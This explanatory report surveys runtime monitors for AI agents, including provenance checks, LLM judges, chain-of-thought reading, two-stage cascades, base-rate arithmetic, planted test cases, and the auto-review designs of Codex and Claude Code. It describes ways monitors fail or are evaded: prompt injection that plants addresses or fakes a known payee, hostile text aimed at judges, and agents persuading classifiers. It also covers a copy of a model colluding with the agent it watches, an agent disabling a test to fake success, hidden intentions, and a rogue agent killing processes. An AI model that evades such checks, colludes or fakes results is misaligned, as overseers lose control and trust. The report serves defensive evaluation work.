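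But unusual behaviour is often harmless. The first run after a company adds a new tool looks unusual to such a monitor, and so does an agent that finds a clever fix. Harm done through common steps looks normal, and if the baseline runs included an unnoticed theft, the monitor would learn to treat theft as normal. A simple chain also uses only the current step, so it can't take into account a key file that the agent opened ten steps earlier. Zhang recommends probabilistic monitors where attacks are varied, but did not test one.

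### Provenance analysis

Provenance analysis asks where each part of a proposed action came from. If the programmer never mentioned an address and no earlier result contained it, the agent has no evident reason to send anything there. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, built a monitor on this idea called ProvenanceGuard. It checks actions that change something outside the agent, such as payments and file edits, before they take effect. A language model carries out most of the checking in three stages:

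1. The tool must suit the task. If a user asks to request $30 from Daniel, a tool that sends money to Daniel fails.
2. The values passed to the tool must be derivable from the user's request or from earlier results. An amount of $300 would fail in the same example, but $1,700 passes if the user owes two months' rent at $850.
3. The context must leave only one reasonable action. If the user says only to "handle" a payment request, the agent could pay it or decline it, so the monitor blocks the action, and the agent should ask.

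In the third stage, the model is not shown what the agent proposed, which makes it less likely to rationalise the agent's choice.

She and her colleagues tested ProvenanceGuard on two sets of traces. For the first, they had GPT-5 attempt Agent-SafetyBench tasks that lacked necessary information, then labelled the traces by hand, 148 as misaligned and 34 as aligned. "Misaligned" here means that the agent misunderstood the user, not that it was malicious. The second set came from WorkBench, a benchmark of office tasks, and contained 62 traces in which GPT-4 took wrong actions and 326 in which it succeeded at least partly. They compared ProvenanceGuard with asking a model only whether the action was misaligned, and with asking all the provenance questions in a single prompt. The figures are averages over 11 models.

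| | Simple prompt | Provenance questions in one prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned traces missed, Agent-SafetyBench | 44.3% | 14.7% | 2.1% |
| Misaligned traces missed, WorkBench | 32.4% | 20.9% | 18.7% |
| Aligned traces interrupted, Agent-SafetyBench | 10.9% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Successful traces interrupted, WorkBench | 31.2% | 36.8% | 13.0% |

Better questions account for most of the improvement in detection. The separate stages also help, especially by reducing interruptions on WorkBench. The small increase in interruptions on aligned traces was not statistically significant, but with only 34 traces the test could easily have missed a real difference. Some of the WorkBench interruptions may have been justified, since an agent can succeed by correctly guessing what an unclear request meant.

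ProvenanceGuard averaged 3.6 model calls per case and cost about $0.011, compared with $0.003 for the simple prompt. It took 2.9 seconds per case with a fast commercial model and 7.5 seconds with a small model on the researchers' own hardware.

The method exempts content the agent is supposed to write, such as the body of an email or, for a coding agent, the code itself. The monitor also judges each action against the agent's own plan, so an action that follows a bad plan can pass. Neither benchmark recorded plans, so GPT-5 reconstructed them partly from the actions being tested, which may have made some actions look more justified than they were.

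She and her colleagues did not test attacks, and prompt injection would be hard to catch. The second stage accepts values from earlier tool results, so it would accept an address that an attacker had planted on a web page the agent had read. The monitor would have to detect that sending data to that address did not serve the user's request.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge reads a written policy along with part or all of a trace, and returns a verdict. Unlike a fixed rule, it can weigh circumstances that nobody listed, such as the programmer's request for a backup. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a classifier that reviews each of the coding agent's tool calls before it runs. According to an unofficial summary by gu-log (2026), the operator can specify which domains and storage locations count as internal, change the 20 or more default blocking rules, and add exceptions. One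 default exception lets the agent install packages that the project already declares.

A judge can also grade severity. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports using a model to re-grade flagged sessions from 0 to 10. A reversible change to a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. Fixed examples like these help the judge score sessions consistently.

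Without such guidance, the verdict depends heavily on which model is judging. With the simple prompt in the study by She and colleagues, GPT-5 missed 2% of the misaligned WorkBench traces, while GPT-4.1 missed 65%. GPT-5 was also much stricter in general, interrupting 45% of the successful traces, compared with 15% for GPT-4.1. A judge can also be attacked through its input, because a trace may contain text from a hostile web page, and an attacker can aim that text at the judge as well as the agent.

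### What the chain of thought adds

Suppose the calendar agent opens a configuration file that contains an administrator's key. Its chain of thought might show that it is looking for the date format, or that it lacks permission to merge the fix and needs a key that has it. The file access is identical in both cases, but in the second, a monitor that reads the chain of thought could raise an alarm before the agent uses the key. The chain of thought can also help responders distinguish a mistake from deliberate overreach.

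However, the written reasoning may omit the real reason for an action, and it may become harder to read as models change. It can also mislead a judge by offering a plausible excuse. An unofficial summary by samsen-knowledge says that Anthropic removes the agent's reasoning from what the auto mode classifier reads, so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action. This also discards any admission of unsafe behaviour in the reasoning. A compromise is to use the reasoning only to raise alarms, never to cancel them.

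Reading the chain of thought would not help a monitor catch the calendar package. The agent did not know that the package's script would steal the keys, so its reasoning would contain only a plan to install a date library.

### How harmless steps add up

One of the tasks that Wang and colleagues used to test AgentSpec tells a household robot to find a mug, fill it with water, pick it up, find a laptop and pour. Each action is harmless by itself, and the same sequence would be fine if the last object were a houseplant. A step-level monitor that receives only the word "pour" must treat both cases the same, so it either allows the robot to pour water on the laptop or stops it from watering the plant. AgentSpec avoids this by checking what the robot is about to pour onto.

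A monitor can judge the last step from the state just before it if that state contains everything relevant, but often it doesn't. An upload may be dangerous because of what the agent read an hour earlier, and the upload command may not mention the source. Quantities can also add up. For example, an agent could make twenty payments of $90 under a policy that requires approval for anything over $100. A trajectory-level monitor judges each step together with the steps before it, so it can treat identical steps differently.

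Judging actions in the context of the whole run makes monitoring slower or more expensive. A judgement made only at the end of the run may come too late to prevent harm. If the monitor rereads the whole history before every action, the amount of text it processes grows as quickly as it would when storing the full input of every model call. The monitor can read a running summary instead, but the summary may leave out a detail needed to judge the behaviour. Long inputs also cause the same dilution that affected Google DeepMind's simpler probes.

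Snowflake, a company that sells data and AI software, has built a trajectory-level detector called Dangerous Agent Activity Detection. All the results below are the company's own. Software first removes access keys and user identities from each trajectory. A small model then screens the trajectories and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model, which examines them with more context, such as the user's role and permissions. The stronger model returns a decision, supporting evidence, a short rationale and a confidence score.

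In a three-week trial on about 6,000 sessions from staff whose job is to test systems by attacking them, the detector at first found risky activity by every participant. It issued no alerts once it took into account what they were authorised to do. In a second trial, on about 12,000 trajectories from engineers, it flagged three people. One case was a real incident in which a rogue agent terminated a process for all users of a cloud workspace. The other two were ordinary development tasks that resembled network mapping.

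Snowflake says it now runs the detector on about 18,000 internal trajectories a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or fewer than 36. These figures suggest that context removes many false alarms, but Snowflake does not report the detector's recall. In one evaluation, three other models reviewed every trace, including those the detector had passed, and people examined the cases where the models disagreed. A harmful run that all three models passed would still have gone unnoticed.

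### What a two-stage cascade costs

Snowflake's design is a cascade, in which a cheap detector decides which cases an expensive one examines. Suppose the first stage costs 1% as much as running the agent's own model and forwards 5% of cases. The second stage costs 30% as much as running the agent on the cases it examines. If forwarded cases are of average length, the total is

1% + (5% × 30%) = 2.5%

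Running the second stage on everything would cost 30%, twelve times as much. The saving comes at the price of some recall. If the first stage forwards 95% of unsafe cases and the second flags 90% of the unsafe cases it receives, the combined recall is

95% × 90% = 85.5%

Out of 1,000 unsafe cases, the first stage forwards 950 and the second flags 855. Even a perfect second stage would miss the 50 that were never forwarded. Lowering the first stage's threshold raises both recall and cost. If the first stage forwarded 10% of all cases and 98% of the unsafe ones, and the second stage still caught 90% of the unsafe cases it received, recall would rise to 88.2% and the cost to 4%.

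The 90% has to be the second stage's recall on forwarded cases. If it were measured on all unsafe cases, the combined recall could be anywhere from 85%, if the two stages never missed the same case, to 90%, if the second stage also missed everything the first stage missed.

The auto mode classifier also has two stages. According to gu-log's summary of Anthropic's own evaluation, the second stage reduced the false positive rate on 10,000 real tool calls from 8.5% to 0.4%. It also raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. The second stage therefore flagged about 89% of the unsafe actions that reached it, close to the 90% in the worked example.

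In a cascade of this kind, the second stage can only clear cases that the first has flagged, so it can't raise recall. Kramár and colleagues instead used two thresholds. Their probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and passes the rest to a language model. Cases with very high scores are therefore flagged even if the language model would have missed them. With 8% of prompts going to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide.

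## How accurate are monitors, and what does a quiet monitor prove?

Researchers usually measure recall and false positive rates on test sets in which about half of the runs are unsafe. In real use, unsafe runs are probably much rarer, so most of the alarms from a monitor that did well in testing can be false. A lack of alarms is also hard to interpret, because it could mean either that there was no harm or that the monitor couldn't detect it.

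### The base-rate problem

Suppose a company's agents complete 1,000,000 runs, of which 100 are unsafe, and its monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The monitor flags 90 of the unsafe runs. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 safe runs, or 9,999. Precision is therefore 90 out of 10,089, or about 0.9%, so reviewers would have to read about 112 flagged runs for each unsafe one.

In general, with recall r, false positive rate f and base rate b,

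precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

At 50% precision there are as many false alarms as true ones, so f(1 − b) = rb. In the example this requires

f = 0.9 × 0.0001 / 0.9999 ≈ 0.009%

or about nine false alarms per 100,000 safe runs. If unsafe actions are equally rare, the 0.4% false positive rate reported for Anthropic's auto mode classifier is over 40 times too high. Better recall hardly helps. A monitor that caught all 100 unsafe runs but kept its 1% false positive rate would have a precision of 1.0%, whereas cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision to 8.3%.

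On a test set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe runs, the original monitor would have a precision of 98.9%. Most test sets have a similar balance. In five benchmarks of agent trajectories listed in *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), 41% to 53% of the runs are unsafe. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), which concerns failed tasks rather than unsafe ones, uses an extreme test set, in which 87% of the runs had failed. Its detectors had a precision of 97% to 99% on that set. With the same error rates, one of them would have a precision of 25% if 5% of runs failed and 6% if 1% did.

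*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a published monitor flagged 84.7% of runs attacked by prompt injection and 22.1% of runs without an attack. If 2% of runs are attacks, its precision, the share of flagged runs that are attacks, is 7.3%. Another detector had an AUROC of 0.88, meaning it would score a random attacked run above a random run without an attack 88% of the time. With its threshold set to catch 80% of attacks, it raised 12 false alarms for each true one at the same 2% attack rate. Precision depended as much on which safe runs were in the test as on how rare the attacks were.

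### Formal monitors that flagged 29.3% of benign runs

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) checked recorded runs of GPT-4o on AgentDojo against five temporal rules, each requiring an approval before a type of risky action, such as deleting something, moving money or sending data out. The rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) and 36 of 123 benign runs (29.3%). Because there were so few benign runs, the 95% confidence interval for the second figure runs from 22% to 38%. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) cite these detection and false-alarm results in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, a study of checks that run just before an agent changes a database.

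The rules performed badly largely because the records contained no approvals. AgentDojo gives the agent one user message at the start, so the user cannot approve anything later. A rule against unapproved transfers therefore flags every transfer. In the banking tasks, where legitimate work also involves moving money, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of benign runs.

Some records do include approvals. In τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks, Kekatos and colleagues found that users gave explicit permission before a change in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs. The rules might raise fewer false alarms on such records. But τ-bench contains no labelled attacks, so the researchers could not measure detection and false alarms together. The 29.3% false alarm rate is therefore a fair measure of these rules on incomplete records, but it doesn't show that formal monitors in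 general have a rate this high.

A more specific rule, which flagged a transfer only if the payee had not appeared in the user's earlier account data, did better. Compared with the general transfer rule, it cut false alarms from 11 of 25 benign banking runs to 6, while detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The sample of benign runs is tiny, but the reduction in false alarms was statistically significant when Kekatos and colleagues pooled runs from all the models in the AgentDojo records.

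Detection also has to come early enough to be useful. The five general rules fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of successful attacks and at that call in another 17.7%. A monitor that can block actions could have stopped both groups, but one that needs a few minutes of human review could have stopped few of them, because the typical early warning came just one tool call before the harmful one.

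### How LLM monitors perform

In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a monitor on 149 recorded runs, 81 unsafe and 68 safe. The runs came from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of office tasks in which simulated colleagues sometimes press the agent to do something unsafe. The monitor rated every action, read alongside the records before it, as benign, suspicious or malicious. One malicious rating or three suspicious ones flagged the run. The monitor flagged 81.5% of the unsafe runs and 11.8% of the safe ones.

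Some of those detections were rejections by Anthropic's safety filters, which blocked 16 of the monitor's 1,215 requests, usually because the trace contained harmful material. The researchers counted each rejection as an alarm. If they had not, recall could be as low as 64.2%. In one case, a filter rejected a request because the agent's task was to take screenshots "silently", and accepted it once the researchers removed that word. Treating rejections as alarms is sensible in deployment, but it makes recall depend on a filter that the company does not control and that the provider may change.

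The researchers also tested a version in which rules chose which actions the monitor would read, reducing model calls from 8.15 to 2.33 per run. A language model had refined the rules and the monitor's instructions by studying earlier mistakes. This version flagged 72.8% of unsafe runs and 5.9% of safe ones. Some of the extra misses came from poor records. For example, the benchmark recorded browser clicks by element number, so the rules could not distinguish a harmless button from a dangerous one.

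Recall was 95% on the runs used for tuning but 72.8% on new tasks, so a company that tests a monitor on the examples used to build it will probably overestimate its recall.

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tested three other models on the related question of whether a trace contained something the user should be told. Each of its three benchmarks had 50 samples that warranted disclosure and 50 that did not. The table includes two of these results. The last column is calculated from the error rates.

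| Monitor and test | Cases that warranted an alarm, flagged | Other cases flagged | False alarms per true alarm if 1 case in 10,000 warrants one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five formal rules, AgentDojo | 70.1% | 29.3% | 4,200 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 reading every action, OpenAgentSafety | 81.5% | 11.8% | 1,400 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 reading selected actions, OpenAgentSafety | 72.8% | 5.9% | 800 |
| GLM-5.3, SpecGAP | 70% | 24% | 3,400 |
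| GPT-5.6 Luna, FeedbackTrace | 90% | 88% | 9,800 |

These error rates are imprecise. The 11.8% rate is based on 68 safe runs, so its 95% confidence interval is about 6% to 22%. The OpenAgentSafety runs were also unusually clear, because Zhang and colleagues kept only runs where a rule-based checker and a GPT-4.1 judge agreed. Ambiguous runs would probably have produced more errors of both kinds.

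The last column may be too pessimistic, though, because safe runs in a benchmark often contain a temptation or a failed attack, while most real runs are routine. Snowflake's detector flags under 0.2% of internal trajectories, so its false positive rate on that traffic can't be anywhere near 12%, though the low alarm rate could also reflect missed harm. A company can only learn its own false positive rate by measuring it on its own traffic.

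Results from other tests are harder to interpret. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that 39.4% to 57.9% of the alarms from mainstream monitors were on safe runs, but this range depends on how many unsafe runs the test contained. *ATBench* (2026) has 1,000 trajectories checked by people, 497 of them unsafe, including some in which the danger appears long after its cause. GPT-5.4 reached an F1 score of 76.7% on this test. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, so it doesn't show either separately. If the score treats "unsafe" as the class to detect, a monitor that flagged every trajectory would get 66%.

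Dantas and colleagues used a standard medical scale to grade the evidence behind nine main claims in research on making agents' plans safe. Seven received the lowest grade, which means further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures.

### Comparing a monitor with chance

GPT-5.6 Luna has 90% recall in the table, but it also flagged 88% of the other samples. That is little better than flagging 90% of all runs at random, which would give 90% recall and a 90% false positive rate. Recall alone doesn't show whether a monitor is better than random flagging, so *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for LLM monitors, scores each monitor on both misses and false alarms.

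A similar mistake can make a useless safeguard look effective. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) studied a rule-based monitor that abstains, or withholds the agent's answer, after a second tool error or if the answer contains a number that no tool returned. Gurram ran it on 300 tasks with each of three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

| Model | Answers withheld | Wrong answers without the monitor | Wrong answers with the monitor | Expected if the monitor withheld as many at random |
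|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.3% | 55.3% | 31.3% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.0% | 45.0% | 37.0% | 32.9% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 13.3% | 43.0% | 39.0% | 37.3% |

The monitor reduced wrong answers for all three models, but any system that withholds answers will do that, because a withheld answer can't be wrong. The right comparison is with withholding the same number of answers at random, which tests how well the monitor chooses which answers to withhold. The monitor did no better than chance on any of the three models. An earlier version of Gurram's paper claimed that the monitor helped every model that called tools. The new version withdraws this claim and attributes the apparent benefit to the number of answers withheld.

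The labels behind these results may be unreliable. To decide which answers were wrong, Gurram used a rule that looked for words from a stored reference text, and on a sample of other runs this rule agreed with human annotators no better than chance. If the labels are close to random, even a good monitor will look random. Gurram had better data for a fourth model, GPT-4o-mini, because a program could recompute what the tools should have returned. The monitor withheld this model's answers on 186 tasks. Without the monitor, the model got 100 of those tasks wrong, whereas 186 tasks chosen at random would have included about 130 that it got wrong. Part of that gap comes from variation between runs, but the monitor did not beat random choice even with better labels. The study concerns wrong answers rather than unsafe actions, but the same comparison applies to a monitor that stops runs, because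 stopping half of them at random would prevent about half the harm.

### What zero alarms can show

A monitor with a 1% false positive rate should raise about 100 false alarms in 10,000 safe runs. If it raises none, it has most likely stopped working or stopped receiving records. A lack of alarms can be informative if someone has confirmed that the monitor works and has a false positive rate close to zero. Alarms can also be informative if reviewers have checked every one and found them all false.

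Suppose that n independent runs produce no genuine alarm. If the true rate of genuine alarms were q, the probability of this would be (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of q that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 quiet runs, the company can be 95% confident that genuine alarms occur in no more than about 0.03% of runs. This bound covers only events that the monitor would detect. If the true rate of unsafe runs is p and recall is r, genuine alarms occur at a rate of rp, so

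p ≤ 3/(rn)

At 90% recall, 10,000 quiet runs put an upper bound of about 0.033% on the rate of unsafe runs. At 10% recall the bound is 0.3%, and at zero recall there is none. If reviewers sometimes dismiss genuine alarms, the recall figure has to count those as misses too.

By the same bound, a company would need about 33,000 safe runs without a false alarm to establish with 95% confidence that a monitor's false positive rate is below 0.009%. Zhang and colleagues tried their monitor on two simulated systems of several agents, and it raised no false alarms in ten safe runs of each. For each system, that result is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 26%. This figure comes from the exact formula, because 3/n is too rough for such a small n.

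Runs often aren't independent. If 10,000 runs consist of the same 100 scheduled tasks repeated 100 times, the evidence may be closer to 100 independent runs, which would give a bound of 3% instead of 0.03%. Alarms can cluster too. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a probe that was meant to flag 5% of safe tool calls. If the flags had been independent, they would have affected about 69% of episodes, but they affected 59% because some episodes collected several flags. A company therefore can't reliably use a monitor's error rate on single actions to work out how often the monitor will interrupt whole runs.

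Monitors do sometimes stay quiet when an agent fails. *Cadence* (2026) examined a rule-based monitor that advises a coding agent when its actions match a known bad pattern. The agent failed 152 of 300 tasks, and the monitor never fired in 35 of those failures. In those 35, the agent edited the wrong part of the code, wrote a faulty fix or left the repair incomplete, through actions that looked normal. These were failed tasks rather than harmful ones, but an unsafe change made through ordinary edits would be just as hard for such rules to catch.

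A monitor can also stay quiet because of a bug. Kekatos and colleagues' software initially treated the letters "ack" in a tool's name as a sign of approval, so it mistook tools for the messaging service Slack for approvals. It also mistook some tools that only read data for approvals or payments. Fixing these errors raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1%.

### Estimating recall with planted test cases

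Dividing by recall requires an estimate of recall, which ordinary traffic rarely provides because nobody knows how many unsafe cases went unnoticed. Companies can plant known unsafe cases among the runs that the monitor examines and count how many it flags. If it flags 90 of 100, estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 83% to 94%. Using the lower end is safer when calculating the bound on unsafe runs.

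Tests that plant errors also need matching runs without them. In Gurram's study, software changed one detail of an agent's first tool call, for example requesting the weather in Manchester instead of London. The part of the monitor that looked for tool errors fired on 3.2% of 374 altered runs and on 3.5% of the same tasks without the alteration, so the planted errors did not make it fire more often. Among 376 pairs of runs in which the altered call executed normally, the alteration raised the share of wrong answers from 26.3% to 71.0%.

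Planted cases may also be easier to detect than real ones. Testers can plant only what they think of, and the people who built the monitor may have thought of the same things. One check tested by Zheng and colleagues verifies that an action's safety conditions still hold at the moment the agent changes the database. It allowed no unsafe changes in 3,520 trials on the kinds of problem it was designed for, which by the 3/n rule would suggest a failure rate below 0.1%. But when the researchers tried five hazards that its conditions did not mention, such as an approval that had expired since the agent read it, the check allowed the unsafe change in all 100 trials.

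Artificial cases can also contain obvious clues. The cheaper version of the monitor caught all 20 attacks in Zhang and colleagues' simulated systems, compared with 72.8% of unsafe runs on the public benchmark, although the tasks and agents differed. The researchers suggest testing against attackers who know about the monitor and avoid explicit cues in their cover stories.

Tests without an adversary can miss a serious weakness. Kekatos and colleagues' rule about unfamiliar payees used the trace to determine who was familiar, and an attacker can write text that ends up in the trace. When the researchers added one line that presented the attacker's account as an existing contact, the rule missed 94% of the 403 attacks it had previously flagged, and a similar rule for email recipients missed 99% of 203. They then changed the rules to trust only names returned by a lookup that the agent had requested,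 and the added line no longer worked. On ordinary traces, the original and revised rules had identical detection and false alarm rates.

Planted cases can also be harder to catch than real ones. Testers may disguise attacks more carefully than most real attackers would, and an agent that deletes the wrong folder by mistake does not try to hide it. A company cannot know in advance whether its planted cases will be easier or harder than real ones. It can reduce the risk of misjudging the monitor by drawing cases from real incidents, having people who did not build the monitor write others, and reporting recall separately for each type of harm. A monitor with 95% recall for stolen keys and 0% for sabotaged tests could show high overall recall if most of the planted cases involve keys.

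### Layers with the same blind spots

Two monitors that each miss 10% of unsafe runs would together miss 1% only if their misses were independent. Suppose instead that both monitors always miss the same 5% of unsafe runs, and that their other misses are independent. Each monitor still misses 10%, but together they miss about 5.3%. A third monitor of the same kind would reduce this to just over 5.0%, whereas three fully independent monitors would miss 0.1%.

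For example, Zheng and colleagues ran an experiment comparing the check on safety conditions with two simpler checks. One blocks an action if the relevant record has changed, and the other blocks it if anything the database tracks has changed. The simpler checks stopped three of the five unexpected hazards, so adding them would help, but they also blocked 80% and 100% of harmless changes. All three checks still allowed an agent to delete a file that another job had just started using, and to expand a job after its quota had run out, because the information about these dangers was in separate tables that none of the checks examined.

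Agreement between monitors is weak evidence that they are right. Kekatos and colleagues ran their rules through four programs, and each flagged the same 347 of 483 attack sequences. Their agreement is good evidence that the programs applied the rules correctly, but all four missed the other 136 sequences because they used the same rules.

Different models can also fail together when they receive the same inadequate information. Gurram asked a panel of three models to judge whether answers were correct, using reference texts that described the task but didn't contain the right answer. Altering a tool call raised the true error rate by 22.0 percentage points across 1,085 pairs of runs, but the panel's verdicts implied a rise of 2.5 points. Three human annotators who saw the same references had the same difficulty, though they agreed closely with each other. In 18 cases where their majority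 disagreed with a check based on the tools' actual results, those results supported the check in 16 and the other two were ambiguous.

False alarms can be correlated too. Suppose the company in the million-run example acts only when two monitors both flag a run, and each has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. If their errors were independent, they would both flag 81 unsafe runs and about 100 safe ones, for a precision of about 45%. In practice, if one monitor flags a legitimate security test as an attack, the other probably will too, so they would both flag many more than 100 safe runs.

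Companies can measure how much two monitors' blind spots overlap by running both on the same planted cases and counting how many both miss. Two monitors are more likely to miss different cases if they use different evidence, such as conversations for one and kernel events for the other, than if they are two models with the same prompt.

### Using a model to monitor its own copies

A company may use a copy of an agent's model to monitor the agent. The copy is as capable as the agent, so it can follow technical work that a weaker model might misunderstand. It can also start with a fresh context and instructions to look for problems, whereas the agent may have spent an hour trying to finish the task.

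An agent and a monitor that use the same model are likely to make the same mistakes. If the model mistakes an irreversible command for a reversible one, the agent may run it and the monitor may approve it. Hostile text that misleads the agent may also mislead the monitor when it reads the trace. If training has given the model a goal that its developer did not intend, the monitor may share that goal and deliberately let the agent's actions pass.

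There is little evidence on how much this matters. Gurram found that GPT-4o was more lenient by 12 percentage points when judging its own traces, but the sample had 50 traces and the confidence interval ran from 1 to 24 points. Models in the study did not generally favour others from the same company. They were judging whether answers were correct, so the results do not establish how a model would treat a copy of itself that had done something unsafe.

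*CURA* (2026) reports how often two agents declared failure on 361 computer tasks. The stronger agent solved 290 and failed 71, but never declared a failure. The weaker agent solved 113 and declared failure 142 times. A more capable agent is therefore not necessarily more forthcoming about its failures. This result doesn't rule out same-model monitoring, because a separate copy of the model that examines the trace is in a better position than an agent reporting on itself.

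A copy of the agent is reasonable as an extra monitor but a poor choice as the only one. A company can test what the copy adds by planting mistakes the agent is known to make and comparing how many the copy and a different model catch. Rules that don't depend on a model's judgement, such as a block on unlisted addresses, would still apply if both the agent and its copy were wrong.

In September 2026, OpenAI stated that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor. This could lower the recall of any monitor that relies on an agent's chain of thought. Switching to another such monitor may therefore not help, and two of them could lose recall together. A company that adopts a new agent model needs to measure recall again. If recall has fallen from 90% to 45%, the upper limit on unsafe behaviour doubles for the same number of quiet runs.

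## What happens after a monitor raises an alarm?

An alarm prevents harm only if a person or a program responds before the harm is complete. Stronger responses interrupt more of the agent's work, including harmless work, and none of them can make leaked information secret again.

### Responses in order of force

Suppose a monitor flags the calendar agent just after the package's script reads the file of access keys. The company has eight main options.

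| Response | What it interrupts | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Log the event | Nothing | Any harm, though the entry helps later investigators |
| Alert a person | Nothing until the person acts | Whatever the agent does in the meantime |
| Ask the user | The action in question, until the user answers | Earlier actions |
| Block the action | That action only | Earlier actions, and the agent may try another route |
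| Pause the run | All further actions by that agent | Earlier actions, and processes that the agent left running |
| Revoke credentials | All use of the keys, by the agent, a thief or anyone else | Copies of data that someone has already taken |
| Roll back | Work done since the last saved state, including good work | Messages, payments and leaks outside the restored system |
| Withdraw the model | Every run that uses the model, most of them harmless | Harm from earlier runs |

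A serious theft calls for several of these, and their order matters. The company should revoke the stolen keys before it restores its files, because a thief whose keys still work can change the files again.

A harness can also roll back single commands. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a study of approval systems for coding agents, uses a harness that reverses a blocked command and gives the agent the reason for the block. This works for changes to files, but reversing an upload command does not retrieve keys that the agent has already uploaded.

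### What a delay allows

The number of actions an agent completes before anyone intervenes is the delay divided by the time per action. An agent that acts every 10 seconds completes 180 actions during a 30-minute review.

Whether that review is useful depends on how long the harm takes. If an agent that acts every ten seconds would delete one customer record per action for five hours, a reviewer who stops it after 30 minutes saves 1,620 of 1,800 records. If the agent steals a set of keys in four actions, the theft is over after 40 seconds. Even a five-minute review would be too late to prevent it, since the agent can take 30 actions in that time.

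A company can avoid the wait by having the monitor pause the run automatically and letting a person review it afterwards. A monitor that takes three seconds to check an action would usually pause the agent before its next one. However, each false alarm idles the agent for 30 minutes, and the action that triggered the alarm will already have taken effect. Stopping that action requires a synchronous check.

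### Which actions wait for a check

A three-second check before every action adds 30% to the running time of an agent that acts every 10 seconds. If only 7.2% of actions need the check, the share in an example OpenAI published for its own coding agent, the added time falls to about 2%.

Operators sort actions by how easily each can be reversed. Version control can restore an edited source file, so a monitor can usually review the edit later. Payments, uploads, changes to a live service and deletions without a backup need review before the agent carries them out.

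This sorting is difficult because the same command can be reversible in one situation and destructive in another. For example, `git reset --hard` returns a project to its last saved version, which is harmless if everything is saved but destroys any unsaved work. The harness for Anthropic's coding agent checks for unsaved work before such a command and passes the result to the monitor. It also checks whether a code upload is going to a public or a private repository, since a team cannot reliably retrieve code that strangers may have copied.

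A company may want to ignore earlier permissions for a few actions. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the documentation for the same harness, states that no rule a user writes in advance can approve deleting certain critical folders.

### Auto-review in OpenAI's Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs by default in a sandbox without network access. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it can typically change only the current project. It must ask for approval to do anything else. Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, sends these requests to a second Codex agent instead of the user.

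OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists what triggers a review: commands that need more permissions, blocked network requests, edits outside the permitted folders, certain calls to external tools, and visits to new websites. The reviewer does not examine actions that the sandbox already allows.

The reviewer receives the exact request and a compact transcript. The transcript typically includes the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, and relevant tool calls and results, but it never includes the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can look up missing context without changing anything, though it rarely does. It also considers what the user wanted, so it may approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested.

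If the reviewer denies a request, Codex gives the agent the reason and tells it not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround. The agent must find a materially safer approach or ask the user. Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. A user can override a denial, but the override covers only one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer can deny it again.

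*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to an automated reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer alternative, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user, whereas manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times.

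In the same snapshot, the reviewer examines only 7.2% of actions. An agent that disables a test inside the project to make its bug fix look successful would get no review. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could act inside the sandbox or write a request that looks harmless. They recommend other kinds of monitoring for that risk, such as chain-of-thought monitoring.

### Auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code

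Claude Code's auto mode also has a model review actions in place of the user, but it sorts actions differently. The harness first applies the user's own rules, then allows most read-only actions and most edits inside the working directory. Nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and most external tools, goes to the two-stage classifier.

Some users have permission rules so broad that the classifier would have little left to check. A rule that allows every Python command, for example, lets the agent run almost any program. Auto mode suspends such rules while it is on.

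The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions, and the agent's tool calls other than simple lookups. It does not receive the agent's own messages or the results of tool calls, so text on a hostile web page cannot reach it directly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that the classifier therefore cannot check where information came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found the name in a search or invented it. Codex's reviewer can check because it receives relevant tool results, but those results also expose it to hostile text. When Anthropic tried including the agent's messages and tool results, its classifier did worse on cases where the agent had overstepped its instructions.

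A separate probe scans tool results for prompt injection before the agent reads them. If the probe finds something suspicious, the harness delivers the content with a warning rather than withholding it. When the agent delegates work to a second agent, the classifier checks the assignment, the second agent's actions, and its finished work. A flag on the finished work also produces only a warning.

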